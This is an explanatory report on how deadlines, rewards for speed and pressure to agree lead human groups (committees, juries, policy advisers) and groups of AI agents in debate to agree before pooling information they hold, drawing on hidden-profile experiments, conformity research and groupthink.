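# Time pressure and premature consensus in human and AI group decisions

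## What makes a consensus premature?

A consensus is premature when a group agrees before using information or doing checks that would have been worth the extra time. This can happen in juries, medical teams, company boards and oversight committees, and in groups of AI models that discuss a question before answering. Time pressure is a likely cause, because a group that must finish soon has less time to find out what its members know. Groups also agree too early without a deadline, and the simplest case involves three people and eleven facts.

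### A unanimous mistake

Suppose a committee of three must appoint one of two candidates, A or B. Seven facts support A and four support B, and every fact carries the same weight. All three members know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each of the other six facts for A is a private signal, a piece of evidence that only one member holds.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Member's count |
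|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All notes pooled | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

If the members start by saying whom they prefer, they find that they all prefer B, and the meeting can end within a minute. If they had read out their notes instead, they would have appointed A. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. The facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option, but the group can identify the right one once members share the facts that only they hold.

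*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced an experimental design in which information is scattered among a group's members. Students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, and the researchers warned them that other members might have different information. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information.

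Discussion hardly corrected the members' first impressions. In the version that tilted everyone towards candidate B, support for B among individual students rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Only seven groups with scattered information chose the best candidate, and in all seven at least two members had already favoured him before the discussion.

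Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases in what people mention. Members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if several people know it. To see the effect of the second bias, suppose each committee member mentions any given fact he knows with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 40% of the time, but a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. On average, the committee will hear roughly 3.2 facts for A and 3.1 for B, so A's lead of seven to four almost disappears even if no one argues unfairly.

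Repetition can also distort judgment. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen alone to descriptions of applicants for a room in a shared flat. Without repetitions, listeners rated one applicant at 60 and another at 46 on a scale of 100. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the stronger one's bad points, listeners rated the two about equally, and an explicit warning to ignore repetitions did not restore the stronger applicant's lead. So a group that keeps returning to what everyone knows can mislead its members even if nobody feels pressure to conform.

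In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, and their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that low motivation doesn't fully explain the failure. More discussion doesn't necessarily help either. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups choose between two professors and found that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when all members held all the facts.

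### Premature, fast and wrong

A consensus is premature when further work would gain more than it would cost. Suppose a group has a 60% chance of being right if it stops now, and ten more minutes of going through everyone's notes would raise that to 80%. If a right answer is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one, the ten minutes are worth $200. Stopping now is premature if those minutes would cost $50 in salaries, but sensible if they would cost $300 because a machine is standing idle, even though the group knows the same amount in both cases.

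A consensus can therefore be fast or wrong without being premature. If all three committee members had held all eleven facts, they could have agreed on A in a minute and lost nothing by it. A jury that hears a convincing liar, and has no means of finding him out, may deliberate for a week and still convict the wrong person, but its verdict is not premature because no unused information was within its reach. A group can also be premature and right, if it skips a check that was worth making and gets lucky. Whether a consensus is premature depends on what the members could reasonably have expected from further work when they stopped, which is harder to observe than a wrong answer.

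### Groups of AI models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers and acts by producing text. An LLM agent is an LLM working on a task, usually with instructions about its role and a record of what has happened so far, and sometimes with tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. The broader term "AI ensemble" covers any group of models, or of runs of one model, whose answers a program combines into one, often by majority vote and often without any communication between them.

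Debate procedures differ mainly in their stopping rule, which determines when the group ends discussion and decides. In *ARLArena* (2026), an odd number of agents first answer independently. If more than half give the same answer, that answer is final. Otherwise each agent receives the competing answers and the reasoning behind them and tries again, until a majority forms or the rounds run out, in which case the program picks one of the remaining answers at random. If three such agents were given the notes of X, Y and Z, all three would presumably answer B at first, and the procedure would stop before any debate. The plain protocol in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) prevents this by always running two rounds of revision, though the agents might simply agree in both.

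Researchers who study groups of AI agents already use the term "premature consensus". *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) separates premature consensus, in which agents quickly settle on a confident wrong answer, from a slow drift, in which they start divided and gradually talk themselves into one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions among AI agents, with 500 successful ones for comparison, and found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A language model assigned most of these labels from the transcripts, and the labels don't account for the downsides of further discussion, so the figures do not measure premature consensus exactly as this report uses the term. They do suggest that agreeing too early is common in failed discussions but does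 not always lead to failure.

### Three ways to detect it

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure* reports how often groups reach consensus separately from how often that consensus is correct, because the rate of agreement alone is not enough to identify premature consensus. Researchers need a benchmark to show that a group left something valuable unused, and they have mostly used three.

One way to judge a group's consensus is to compare it with the choice of a single person or model who holds all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks they built. Single agents with complete information chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the same information scattered among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time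 after discussion. In a smaller trial with human participants on three of the tasks, fully informed people scored 60.4% and groups scored 38.5% after discussion. Because the facts were identical, the difficulty of the tasks cannot explain the gap. However, the comparison ignores the work of pooling information, which a fully informed individual doesn't have to do.

Another benchmark is a vote of the same members before they talk, which shows whether discussion added anything. *Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential in a similar way, by averaging the quality of members' decisions before discussion. In the human trial by Li and colleagues, only 12.5% of choices were right before discussion. Talking tripled accuracy but still left it 22 points short of what the facts allowed, so a group can improve on its first vote and still agree prematurely. Hidden profiles also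 make this benchmark unusually easy to beat, because the designer has arranged for the first vote to be bad.

The comparison that best fits the definition is with the same group given more time. Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds for groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and accuracy went from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then down to 13.3% after twenty. The test used three tasks and had wide error margins, so the rise and fall may be partly noise. Even if extra rounds made no difference, the consensus could still be premature, because the group may spend the extra time repeating what everyone knows. Stronger evidence comes from a further test on 18 tasks, in which accuracy went from 3.7% to 92.6% when the researchers made every GPT-4.1 agent disclose all its information in its opening message. Each agent could have supplied the missing facts in one longer message,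 which strongly suggests that the original consensus was premature.

### What a vote without discussion can do

If talk so often ratifies first impressions, a group might do better to vote in silence. The classic argument for doing so is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take five people facing a question with two possible answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

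10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those premises, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if five people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

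Discussion breaks the premise that members judge independently. In one simple model from the jury literature, the other members copy an opinion leader with some probability. If each of the other four members copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right only about 73% of the time. If they always copy, the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as the leader alone. The vote is then five to none, which looks more impressive than a split vote even though four of the five votes add no information.

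However, keeping people apart does not guarantee independence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of radiologists who each judge the same X-ray, where a poor image misleads them all. Ensembles of AI models have the same problem when the models share blind spots. In a hidden profile, the competence premise fails as well. X, Y and Z would each vote for B, so a secret ballot would return the same wrong answer as their one-minute meeting. Voting without discussion protects the independence of the judgments but leaves private information unshared. Discussion can bring that information out, though it also lets members sway one another.

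### Why people move towards each other's answers

Conformity means switching to an answer because others give it. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) distinguishes two reasons people do this. Informational influence is changing one's answer because other people's answers are evidence about the truth. Normative influence is going along with others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. A junior doctor may defer to three colleagues because she thinks they have seen something she missed, or because she doesn't want to seem difficult. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

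Deutsch and Gerard's experiment tried to separate normative influence from informational influence. Students sat behind partitions and matched the lengths of lines by pressing buttons, after seeing what they took to be three other people's answers. These answers were unanimous and plainly wrong on 24 of the 36 trials. Students working as individuals made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers. Other students were told that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 such errors. Because the false answers were the same in both conditions, Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence, and seven of the fifteen students in the group condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. The samples were small (15 and 13 people), but the students in the group condition made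 more errors even though the prize rewarded only accuracy.

The distinction affects what might help, because secret ballots can relieve the fear of disapproval but will not stop someone from treating the agreement of three mistaken colleagues as good evidence.

### Deadlines, costs and rewards

"Time pressure" covers several arrangements that give a group different reasons to stop.

A group with a fixed deadline gains nothing by deciding early. AI systems can have such deadlines too. The research agents in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) begin shutting down when 90% of their allotted time has passed. If they are still running 200 seconds after the deadline, the software assembles an answer from their board without calling the model.

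Time pressure works differently when each minute of delay does harm but there is no fixed deadline. A surgical team with a bleeding patient has no set time by which it must decide, but another minute of discussion is worthwhile only if it does more good than the delay does harm. This harm therefore affects how much discussion is worth having and which agreements count as premature.

A reward for speed, such as a bonus for the first team to finish, gives members a private reason to hurry even if delay does no harm. If the bonus outweighs the harm from waiting, members gain by stopping while discussion is still worth having. This makes the reward a convergence incentive, meaning anything that rewards members for agreeing, whether or not they are right.

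A requirement to agree, such as a unanimity rule or an instruction to reach consensus, gives a group an incentive to converge even without a deadline. It may lengthen a meeting, since one holdout can keep everyone in the room, but it also makes that person the obstacle to agreement. Stasser and Titus framed their account of biased discussion for groups that had to agree. Such groups often face a deadline as well. If a committee must be unanimous by five o'clock, a member who raises a new fact at ten to five risks leaving it with no decision.

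## Do deadlines and pressure to agree make human groups choose worse?

In most experiments, groups under time pressure make worse choices than groups with plenty of time. But few of these experiments used hidden profiles, and one that did found that time pressure sometimes helped.

In *Group decision making*, Kelly and Karau (1999) asked groups of three to play managers choosing which of two cholesterol-lowering drugs to market. The facts, taken together, always favoured the same drug. The researchers varied which facts every member saw, so that members started out preferring the right drug, mildly preferring the wrong one or strongly preferring the wrong one. They told some groups to decide as quickly as possible and others to take all the time they needed. Time pressure helped the groups that already preferred the right drug and hurt those that mildly preferred the wrong one, as one would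 expect if it simply makes groups stick with their first preference. But groups that strongly preferred the wrong drug tended to do better under time pressure. Kelly and Karau had predicted the opposite, and the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

Steven Karau's doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, used a similar task but let members keep their fact sheets while they talked. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when the initial preference for the wrong drug was strong, the same condition in which it had seemed to help in the 1999 experiment.

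### A reward for speed

In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Bowman (2002) attributed the 1999 result partly to a weak test. The hurried groups only had to imagine that their decision was urgent, and afterwards every group reported feeling little pressure. They also had to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful.

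Bowman therefore ran a stronger version with 354 students in 118 groups of three. Each member's sheet favored drug A, listing seven benefits and four problems for A, and four benefits and seven problems for drug B. The pooled facts favored B, with nine benefits and twelve problems for A, and twelve benefits and nine problems for B. Of 49 students who read everything, 82% preferred B, compared with 13% of the group members, who each saw only their own sheet.

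Groups that chose the right drug could win $60, split three ways, in a draw. In the high-pressure condition, only the fastest correct groups would enter the draw, and each group had a stopwatch on the table but no fixed deadline. In the low-pressure condition, all correct groups would enter, and the experimenter told groups there was no need to rush. Bowman also varied what members could consult. Some had to talk from memory, some kept their sheets, and others received new sheets with their private signals underlined.

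Bowman expected the hurried groups to do better. They did worse:

| During discussion, members had | Correct under high pressure | Correct under low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 18.8% of 16 groups | 20.0% of 15 groups |
| Fact sheets | 23.3% of 30 groups | 44.8% of 29 groups |
| Sheets with private signals underlined | 42.9% of 14 groups | 71.4% of 14 groups |
| All groups together | 26.7% of 60 groups | 44.8% of 58 groups |

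The overall difference of 18 points is barely statistically significant, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 35 points. None of the three separate comparisons reaches the usual threshold, though the one for plain fact sheets comes closest. The test for an interaction was not significant either, so the table does not establish that hurry hurts only when members have their notes. But with 14 to 30 groups in each cell, the test had little chance of detecting an interaction.

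Underlining made a clearer difference. Groups with underlined sheets did better than groups with plain sheets or groups working from memory, but plain sheets gave no significant improvement over working from memory. Hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones. Karau likewise found that groups contributed more private signals and chose better when the sheets labelled those signals.

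Three experiments with nearly the same task thus give the following pattern:

| Members' first preference | Kelly and Karau | Karau | Bowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right drug | Hurry helped | Not tested | Not tested |
| The wrong drug, mildly | Hurry hurt | No harm found | Not tested |
| The wrong drug, strongly | Hurry may have helped | Hurry hurt | Hurry hurt |

The bottom row matters most for hidden profiles, because in those tasks the members start out agreeing on a mistake. The two experiments in which time pressure did harm deserve more weight than the one in which it may have helped. Bowman's experiment had the stronger manipulation, and its result contradicted Bowman's prediction.

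The hurried groups in Bowman's experiment talked for 218 seconds on average, and the unhurried groups for 715. If the right drug had been worth $1,000 more than the wrong one, the unhurried groups' extra accuracy would have been worth about $180, and it took three people about eight more minutes. In that case, the hurried groups on average agreed prematurely unless each person's time cost more than $400 an hour.

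### Was it the lost minutes?

Groups that talked longer were more likely to choose correctly (the correlation was 0.37), so hurried groups may have done worse because they talked less and learned less. But Bowman set the rewards and let the groups decide how long to talk, so the experiment shows the effect of rewarding speed, not the effect of longer discussion by itself.

The causation could partly run in reverse. A group that happens to find facts contradicting its first preference is already closer to the right answer, and will take longer because it has something to argue about. Members of unhurried groups did report more difficulty reaching agreement. The reward for speed also changed more than the length of discussion. Hurried members said they felt more anxious and that their discussions focused more on facts everyone knew. To isolate the effect of discussion length, a researcher would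 have to offer every group the same reward and stop some after four minutes and others after twelve.

When Bowman and his supervisor Gwen Wittenbaum published the experiment ten years later, they replaced the thesis's questionnaire answers with a more informative analysis of what members discussed. According to *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups working from memory favoured facts that everyone knew, as groups in hidden-profile tasks usually do. Groups with sheets favoured facts that not everyone knew, especially when they were not in a hurry. So a reward for speed seems to reduce the benefit of having the sheets.

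The number of private signals a group shares matters, not only how much of the discussion they take up. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the proportion of private signals it pooled, but only 0.25 with the proportion of its discussion spent on them.

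In the committee of X, Y and Z, a discussion can score higher on one of the two measures and lower on the other. The members hold six private signals. If they hurriedly mention two of these and one common fact, two thirds of their discussion concerns private signals, but they have pooled only a third of those signals. If they take longer and mention all six, along with ten remarks about common facts, the private share falls to 38% but the coverage is complete. The second discussion looks less efficient, but it is the one in which the committee finds candidate A. These correlations don't prove that pooling causes good decisions, and they concern information rather than deadlines. They do suggest that a time limit does harm mainly by leaving facts unmentioned, even if it also reduces repetition.

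### When hurry does no harm

In tasks other than hidden profiles, the evidence is mixed. Bowman reviews earlier experiments in which time pressure made groups less creative, worse at monitoring tasks and more likely to abandon the decision procedure they were supposed to follow. The same review lists studies that found no harm. Sethi (2000) found that product development teams under time pressure did not make lower-quality products. In an experiment by Turner (1992), groups told to value accuracy had longer discussions but made no better choices. Bluedorn, Turban and Love (1999) found that sit-down meetings lasted longer than stand-up meetings but also led to no better choices.

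Norbert Kerr's 1981 study of mock juries also found no effect, according to Bowman, who reports that the juries went through similar decision-making processes whatever time limit Kerr gave them. This finding concerns how the juries moved towards a verdict, not whether they got it right. A generous deadline may also have no effect, because a limit can only affect a group that would otherwise have gone past it.

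*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of this research, concludes that time pressure generally impairs group performance because it constrains people's capacity for thought. It is unclear how firmly the evidence supports this conclusion. In *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004), Karau and Kelly described the body of research as small but growing, and the studies use "time pressure" to describe conditions as different as an imagined emergency and a cash prize.

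The 2012 review also separates performance, or how good a decision is, from productivity, which accounts for the time spent. Bowman's hurried groups made about 4.4 correct decisions per hour of discussion, compared with about 2.3 for the unhurried groups. But they also made about twelve wrong decisions an hour, compared with fewer than three for the unhurried groups. A team that has to sort hundreds of minor cases and can easily undo its mistakes might reasonably prefer the higher rate of correct decisions. Output per hour is the wrong measure for a committee with a single important decision to make.

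### What pressure does to attention

Karau and Kelly proposed the attentional focus model in 1992 to explain why time pressure can both help and hurt group decisions. When time is short, finishing becomes the group's main concern, so members concentrate on whatever seems most important for finishing and pay less attention to everything else. Neglecting small talk does no harm and may help, but the group chooses worse if members neglect a fact that should have changed their minds.

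The model therefore implies that decision quality should rise with pressure at first and then fall. A group with no reason to hurry may drift off the subject, so some pressure keeps it on task, but a group with far too little time will ignore information it needs. The model also explains why time pressure helped the groups in the 1999 experiment that already preferred the right drug, since the most prominent facts there supported the right answer.

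It is hard to predict which information members will find prominent. In a strong hidden profile it could be the common facts, which everyone has on their sheet and which all point the same way, or the private signals, because they contradict what the member believes. Kelly and Karau expected the common facts to stand out and found that hurried groups did slightly better. Bowman, who expected the private signals to stand out, found that hurried groups did worse. Bowman concedes that the model can fit both results if the private signals were prominent in one experiment and the common facts in the other, but in that case neither result is evidence for the model.

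The groups with underlined sheets offer a fairer test, because the researcher had made their private signals prominent. If pressure only narrows attention to what stands out, it should have done these groups little harm or even some good. But 42.9% of the hurried groups were right, compared with 71.4% of the unhurried ones, the widest gap of the three. With 14 groups on each side, that gap could be chance, so it doesn't refute the model, but it gives some reason to look for a second cause.

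### The wish to have it settled

Another account focuses more on what people want than on what they notice. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) describe a need for closure, the desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances such as time pressure can raise it in anyone. This need leads people to "seize", or try to get an answer as soon as possible, and then "freeze", or try to keep the answer they have.

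In a hidden profile, group members would first seize on the option they all already prefer, because it is the quickest answer available. They would then not welcome private information that favours the other option, or the person who raises it, because it would reopen the question. In experiments by Kruglanski and Webster (1991), group members judged a dissenter more harshly if he spoke up close to the deadline than if he did so early on. *Groups as epistemic providers* (Kruglanski et al., 2006) links the need for closure to a wider pattern of group behaviour that includes pressure towards uniform opinions, rejection of people who deviate and support for autocratic leaders.

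Much of the evidence for that pattern comes from people's dispositions rather than from deadlines. De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), in *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, filmed groups of four students who played a company committee dividing a bonus among deserving employees. Their first study applied time pressure and also measured each person's dispositional need for closure. Both went with more talk about the task and less friendliness. The second study, which involved no time pressure, found more pressure to conform and less equal participation in groups whose members had a strong dispositional need for closure. There was no correct way to divide the bonus, so neither study could show that such groups decide worse.

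Kelly, Jackson and Hutson-Comeaux (1997) linked time pressure to conformity more directly. According to Bowman, they found that time pressure led groups to rely on normative influence when working on problems with a demonstrably correct answer, where a good argument ought to settle the matter. Isenberg (1981) found that time pressure made members' shares of the talking less equal but did not make the group's decisions less efficient.

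The two accounts have different implications for a chairman with half an hour left. If the trouble is only attention, having members share every fact should be enough. If members have frozen, they may hear the facts and discount them. There is good evidence that people discount facts this way even without a deadline. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that nearly half of all groups would fail a hidden profile even if they exchanged all their information, because individuals judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they already have.

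Announcing preferences early makes this worse. In experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010, also described by Nicholson and colleagues), 61% of people who were not told the other members' preferences solved the hidden profile, compared with 28% of those who were. Among groups that met face to face, 40% found the right answer when they had to exchange facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they had to start with preferences. A hurried group will be tempted to start with a show of hands because that is the quickest way to find out whether there is anything to discuss. However, these experiments did not test whether deadlines actually make groups vote earlier.

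### Pressure to agree without a clock

A group can value agreement for its own sake even when nobody is in a hurry. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) compared groups with a norm of maintaining consensus to groups with a norm of critical thought, using a modified version of Stasser and Titus's task. In both studies, the critical norm improved decisions but the consensus norm did not. Members of the consensus groups thought more highly of information that everyone shared, and how a group valued shared and unshared information predicted its choice well. The norms made no difference to people who decided alone.

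This is weaker evidence against consensus norms than it may seem. The consensus norm didn't improve decisions, but that doesn't show it made them worse, and groups do so badly in hidden profiles anyway that they have little room to get worse. Most groups may also already have a consensus norm. If so, the experiments show that critical norms help, but not whether extra pressure to agree hurts. The norms affected groups but not individuals, which suggests that the trouble arises between members, in what they treat as worth hearing from one another.

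Juries face a much stronger demand for agreement. In most American criminal cases the verdict must be unanimous, and when a jury reports that it is deadlocked, the judge may tell it to try again. Lawyers call this instruction the Allen charge, after an 1896 Supreme Court case, or the dynamite charge, because it is supposed to blast a verdict out of the jury. The original wording asks jurors in the minority to consider whether their doubts are reasonable, given that so many equally honest and intelligent people do not share them. Some courts have since abandoned or softened it, but *Boom Goes the Dynamite* (2025) describes it as still available to judges.

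*The Dynamite Charge* (Thimsen, Bornstein and Miller, 2009) opens with a jury that was pressed for a verdict under something like a deadline. In December 2007, after four days of deliberation, the jury trying John White for shooting a teenager told the judge that it could not agree. The judge replied that it might have to come back the next day, a Sunday two days before Christmas. Forty-five minutes later the jury convicted White of manslaughter. Two jurors later admitted that they had gone along with the others out of frustration, and one of them called the process a joke.

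Smith and Kassin (1993) tested the instruction in *Effects of the Dynamite Charge on the Deliberations of Deadlocked Mock Juries*. Students read the transcript of an assault trial and gave their verdicts. The researchers then formed juries of six, split four to two, some with a majority for conviction and others with a majority for acquittal. They studied the 63 juries that deadlocked. The instruction made jurors in the minority feel coerced and change their votes, and it reduced the pressure felt by jurors in the majority. The instruction also sped up deliberation, but only in juries where the majority wanted to convict.

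So an instruction given to the whole jury put more pressure on the two jurors who disagreed and less on the other four. One reason may be that jurors don't know they are allowed to finish without a verdict. In an earlier experiment by Kassin, Smith and Tulloch, which Thimsen and colleagues describe, 91% of mock jurors who received the instruction believed they had to reach a verdict, compared with 55% of those who did not receive it. Participants in that experiment only exchanged notes, and the researchers wrote the notes that supposedly came from the other jurors. In the 1993 experiment the jurors did talk to each other, but the researchers declared a deadlock after twenty minutes and ended deliberations after fifty. A real jury may argue for days before a judge steps in, and by then the holdouts could be either more stubborn or more tired.

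Neither experiment shows that the instruction leads to wrong verdicts, because Smith and Kassin measured votes and feelings rather than accuracy. A juror who gives in to the majority may have been wrong. Suppose six jurors each have a 70% chance of judging the case correctly, independently of one another, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. If they split four to two, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and the verdict is no more reliable once the two dissenters give in. Six independent votes for the same verdict would be right more than 99% of the time. The court cannot tell these two kinds of unanimity apart, and a 16% chance of error is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

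But hung juries are expensive enough to explain why judges keep using the instruction. Thimsen and colleagues cite one estimate that a trial costs about $10,000 a day. They also cite a survey by Valerie Hans and others, which found that 6.2% of juries in state courts failed to reach a verdict. About a third of those cases went to a second trial, and more than half ended in a plea bargain or a dismissal, so a hung jury does not necessarily lead to a better hearing later.

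A judge can, however, ask for more deliberation without pressing the minority to give in. The American Bar Association recommends that, before deliberations begin, judges encourage all jurors to change their minds if the evidence persuades them, but tell them not to give up an honest conviction merely to return a verdict. Arizona judges may offer a deadlocked jury something new to discuss, whereas the dynamite charge only adds pressure to agree. They can ask whether it would help to have a point of law clarified, hear further argument from the lawyers or even reopen the evidence on a limited question.

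## Does groupthink explain failed decisions?

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, argued in *Groupthink* that a close-knit group can create pressure to agree without any push from outside. He used the word for what happens when the search for agreement "becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He developed the idea in the early 1970s from records of American foreign-policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor. For comparison, he studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

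"Groupthink" had an entry in a Webster's dictionary by 1975, but researchers were slower to test the theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years.

### Janis's causal chain

Janis's mature theory is a causal chain, and Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews the evidence for its links.

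| Step | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group of like-minded people, cut off from outsiders, with no methodical procedure and a leader who promotes a favourite option; stress from an outside threat; low self-esteem, for example after a recent failure |
| Seeking agreement | Members come to want agreement more than criticism |
| Symptoms | Feeling invulnerable, explaining warnings away, trusting the group's own morality, stereotyping opponents, pressing doubters, censoring oneself, believing that everyone agrees, and acting as a "mindguard" who keeps bad news from the leader |
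| Defects of decision | Considering few options, ignoring unwelcome facts, not consulting experts, not re-examining the favourite or the rejected options, making no contingency plan |
| Outcome | A greater chance of failure |

Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink. He expected members of a close group to feel freer to speak, since they have less reason to fear that the others will punish them for it. But he thought closeness also makes them reluctant to create disunity, which inclines each member to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. A member affected by groupthink has been persuaded, at least superficially, and is not just keeping quiet.

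Stress matters because people who share responsibility for a dangerous decision can calm their doubts by reassuring one another, and anyone who reopens the question takes that comfort away. Janis was thinking more of threats than of deadlines, though he conceded that airing every objection could prolong debate when a crisis needs an immediate solution. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead made time pressure an explicit condition when they revised the theory in 1995. In their version, the symptoms of groupthink are more likely when a leader closes off discussion and less likely when the group follows a methodical procedure. They had earlier studied the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. According to Esser, they found five of Janis's seven conditions in that jury but none of the symptoms, and attributed their absence to the jury's methodical way of working.

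Janis's explanation differs from the need for closure in that it depends on members wanting to stay united.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles organised by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after a series of meetings with very able advisers. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had objected strongly in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" at the meetings. According to Janis, Kennedy knew of Schlesinger's misgivings and did not call on him when he polled the advisers. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to press his objections. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never told the other advisers that three officials outside the group had strong objections.

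Schlesinger later described an atmosphere of "assumed consensus". A group can reach that state without anyone applying pressure. In the management scholar Jerry Harvey's Abilene paradox, a Texas family makes a long, hot trip to Abilene because each person thinks the others want to go, though none of them does.

Later historical work has weakened Janis's explanation of the decision. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political losses they might suffer, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had thought (summarised in Turner and Pratkanis). Gleijeses (2009) concluded in *Ships in the Night*, from declassified papers and interviews, that the CIA and the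 White House had misunderstood each other about what the Bay of Pigs operation involved.

Neither finding explains away Schlesinger's silence. But Kennedy, not his advisers, made the decision, and if he had already settled on the invasion for political reasons, a franker meeting might not have stopped it. Gleijeses's account gives more reason to think discussion could have helped, because the two sides held different assumptions and might have discovered the difference if someone had made them spell out the plan.

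### What unanimity does to one person

The best-known laboratory evidence for the pressure of a majority comes from experiments with no close-knit group, leader or crisis. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who called out in turn which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of them before he spoke. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, while the 123 subjects who faced a majority went along with its wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those 12 trials.

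Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities, of up to fifteen, had about the same effect as three. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. In one version the dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's, and subjects still erred only 9% of the time.

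If an ally joined the majority after six trials, the subject's errors jumped to about the level of someone who had been alone throughout. Errors rose less if the ally left the room with the excuse of an appointment with the dean. A committee member who supports a dissenter and then changes sides may therefore give the dissenter little lasting benefit.

Asch's result has held up, though his 36.8% error rate is higher than later estimates. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants, and found an average error rate of 29%, or 25% in the strict replications. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where people value the group more. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern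 and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

Franzen and Mader also asked political questions. For example, 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power when the others had said yes, compared with 29% when the others had said no. Across five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. They call this remarkably close to the result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The gap on opinions combines the effect of a majority saying yes with the effect of a majority saying no, so either effect alone was probably smaller.

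*Manufacturing Pessimism* fairly criticizes how people retell these experiments. It points out that about two thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, and that a notable minority of Asch's subjects never conformed.

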